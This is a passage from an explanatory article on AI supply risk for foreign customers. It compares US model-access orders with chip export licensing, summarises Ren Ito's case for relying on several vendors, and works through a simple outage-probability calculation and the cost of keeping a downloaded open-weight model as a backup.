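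The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand or Brazil. These countries are friendly to the United States, but BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the required reports are filed. AI Singapore can keep and copy every version of SEA-LION, but a Singaporean company needs American permission to import advanced chips to run it. An American cloud company building nearby does not, so Singapore has a reason to rent computing power instead of importing chips.

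Losing access to new chips usually takes effect more slowly than losing a hosted model. Chips already in a country's own data centre keep working, and a government might use them for several more years. But it can't easily add capacity, and each new generation of models may need more memory than its machines have.

The table compares how a foreign customer would fare under an order against a model, like June's, and under a chip restriction that applied to that customer.

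| What the customer has | Order against a model | Restriction on chips |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access, directly or through a cloud partner | Stops at once | May continue from machines the host already runs |
| Dedicated capacity | Stops at once | May continue, but could be hard to expand |
| Accounts with two American vendors | Continues with the other vendor, unless the order covers both | May continue with either |
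| Downloaded open-weight model on rented chips | Continues | Can stop if the host needs a licence to serve the customer |
| Downloaded open-weight model on the customer's own chips | Continues | Continues until the chips wear out or become too small |

The November rule does not settle the legal question from June. It mainly controls the chips going into data centres, and Wiley's lawyers think it narrows the old position on remote access without overturning it. In June, Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could publish technical thresholds for the models it is concerned about, so that customers would know in advance which models were at risk.

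### Several vendors as insurance

Ren Ito, a former Japanese diplomat who co-founded Sakana AI, drew a different lesson from the June order than most European politicians did. In *Access, not ownership, key to AI sovereignty outside US*, Ito (2026) argues that a country does better to have access to several leading models, test them independently and be able to switch between them than to build a national rival to ChatGPT. A foreign government would then gain little by cutting off any one model. Ito adds that models improve so quickly that a lead can vanish within months, and that even tens of billions of dollars may not buy a place among the leaders.

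Ito also wants allies such as Japan to negotiate for continued access, and wants governments to keep enough expertise to interpret their own defence and health data. The goal is to give countries options, whether or not they own a model.

Switching to a competing US vendor may not restore access, because both vendors are subject to the same government. On June 26, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the US government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal." A Japanese company that turned to OpenAI for a replacement for Fable 5 could not get OpenAI's newest model either.

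Simple arithmetic shows how much a shared government matters. Let p be the chance that a vendor's model is unavailable on a given day for its own reasons, and q the chance that a government order blocks both vendors. If the vendors' own failures are independent, the chance of losing both is:

P(both) = q + (1 − q)p²

With p at 2% and no government orders, a customer would lose both models on about one day in seven years. With q at only 0.5%, the customer would lose both on about two days a year, almost always because of a government order. Adding a third American vendor would barely reduce that number.

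However, older models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, stayed available throughout June, so a customer with both vendors was never close to losing all access. A second vendor also protects against technical failures, price rises and commercial disputes, which are probably more common than government orders.

Ito also argues mainly against building a national champion, which costs much more than downloading a model someone else has trained. A downloaded model can be one of the options Ito recommends, and it is the only one a foreign government can't withdraw overnight. The Leeds hospital could use Fable 5 for daily work, keep Opus 4.8 and a GPT model as tested replacements, and store a copy of Inkling-Small in case all three became unavailable.

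Storing the copy costs very little. Hugging Face lists eight suitable chips at $22 an hour, so running Inkling-Small for 19 days would have cost about $10,000. But other customers who had lost access might want the same chips that week, so a hospital that can't wait would need to reserve or buy its own.
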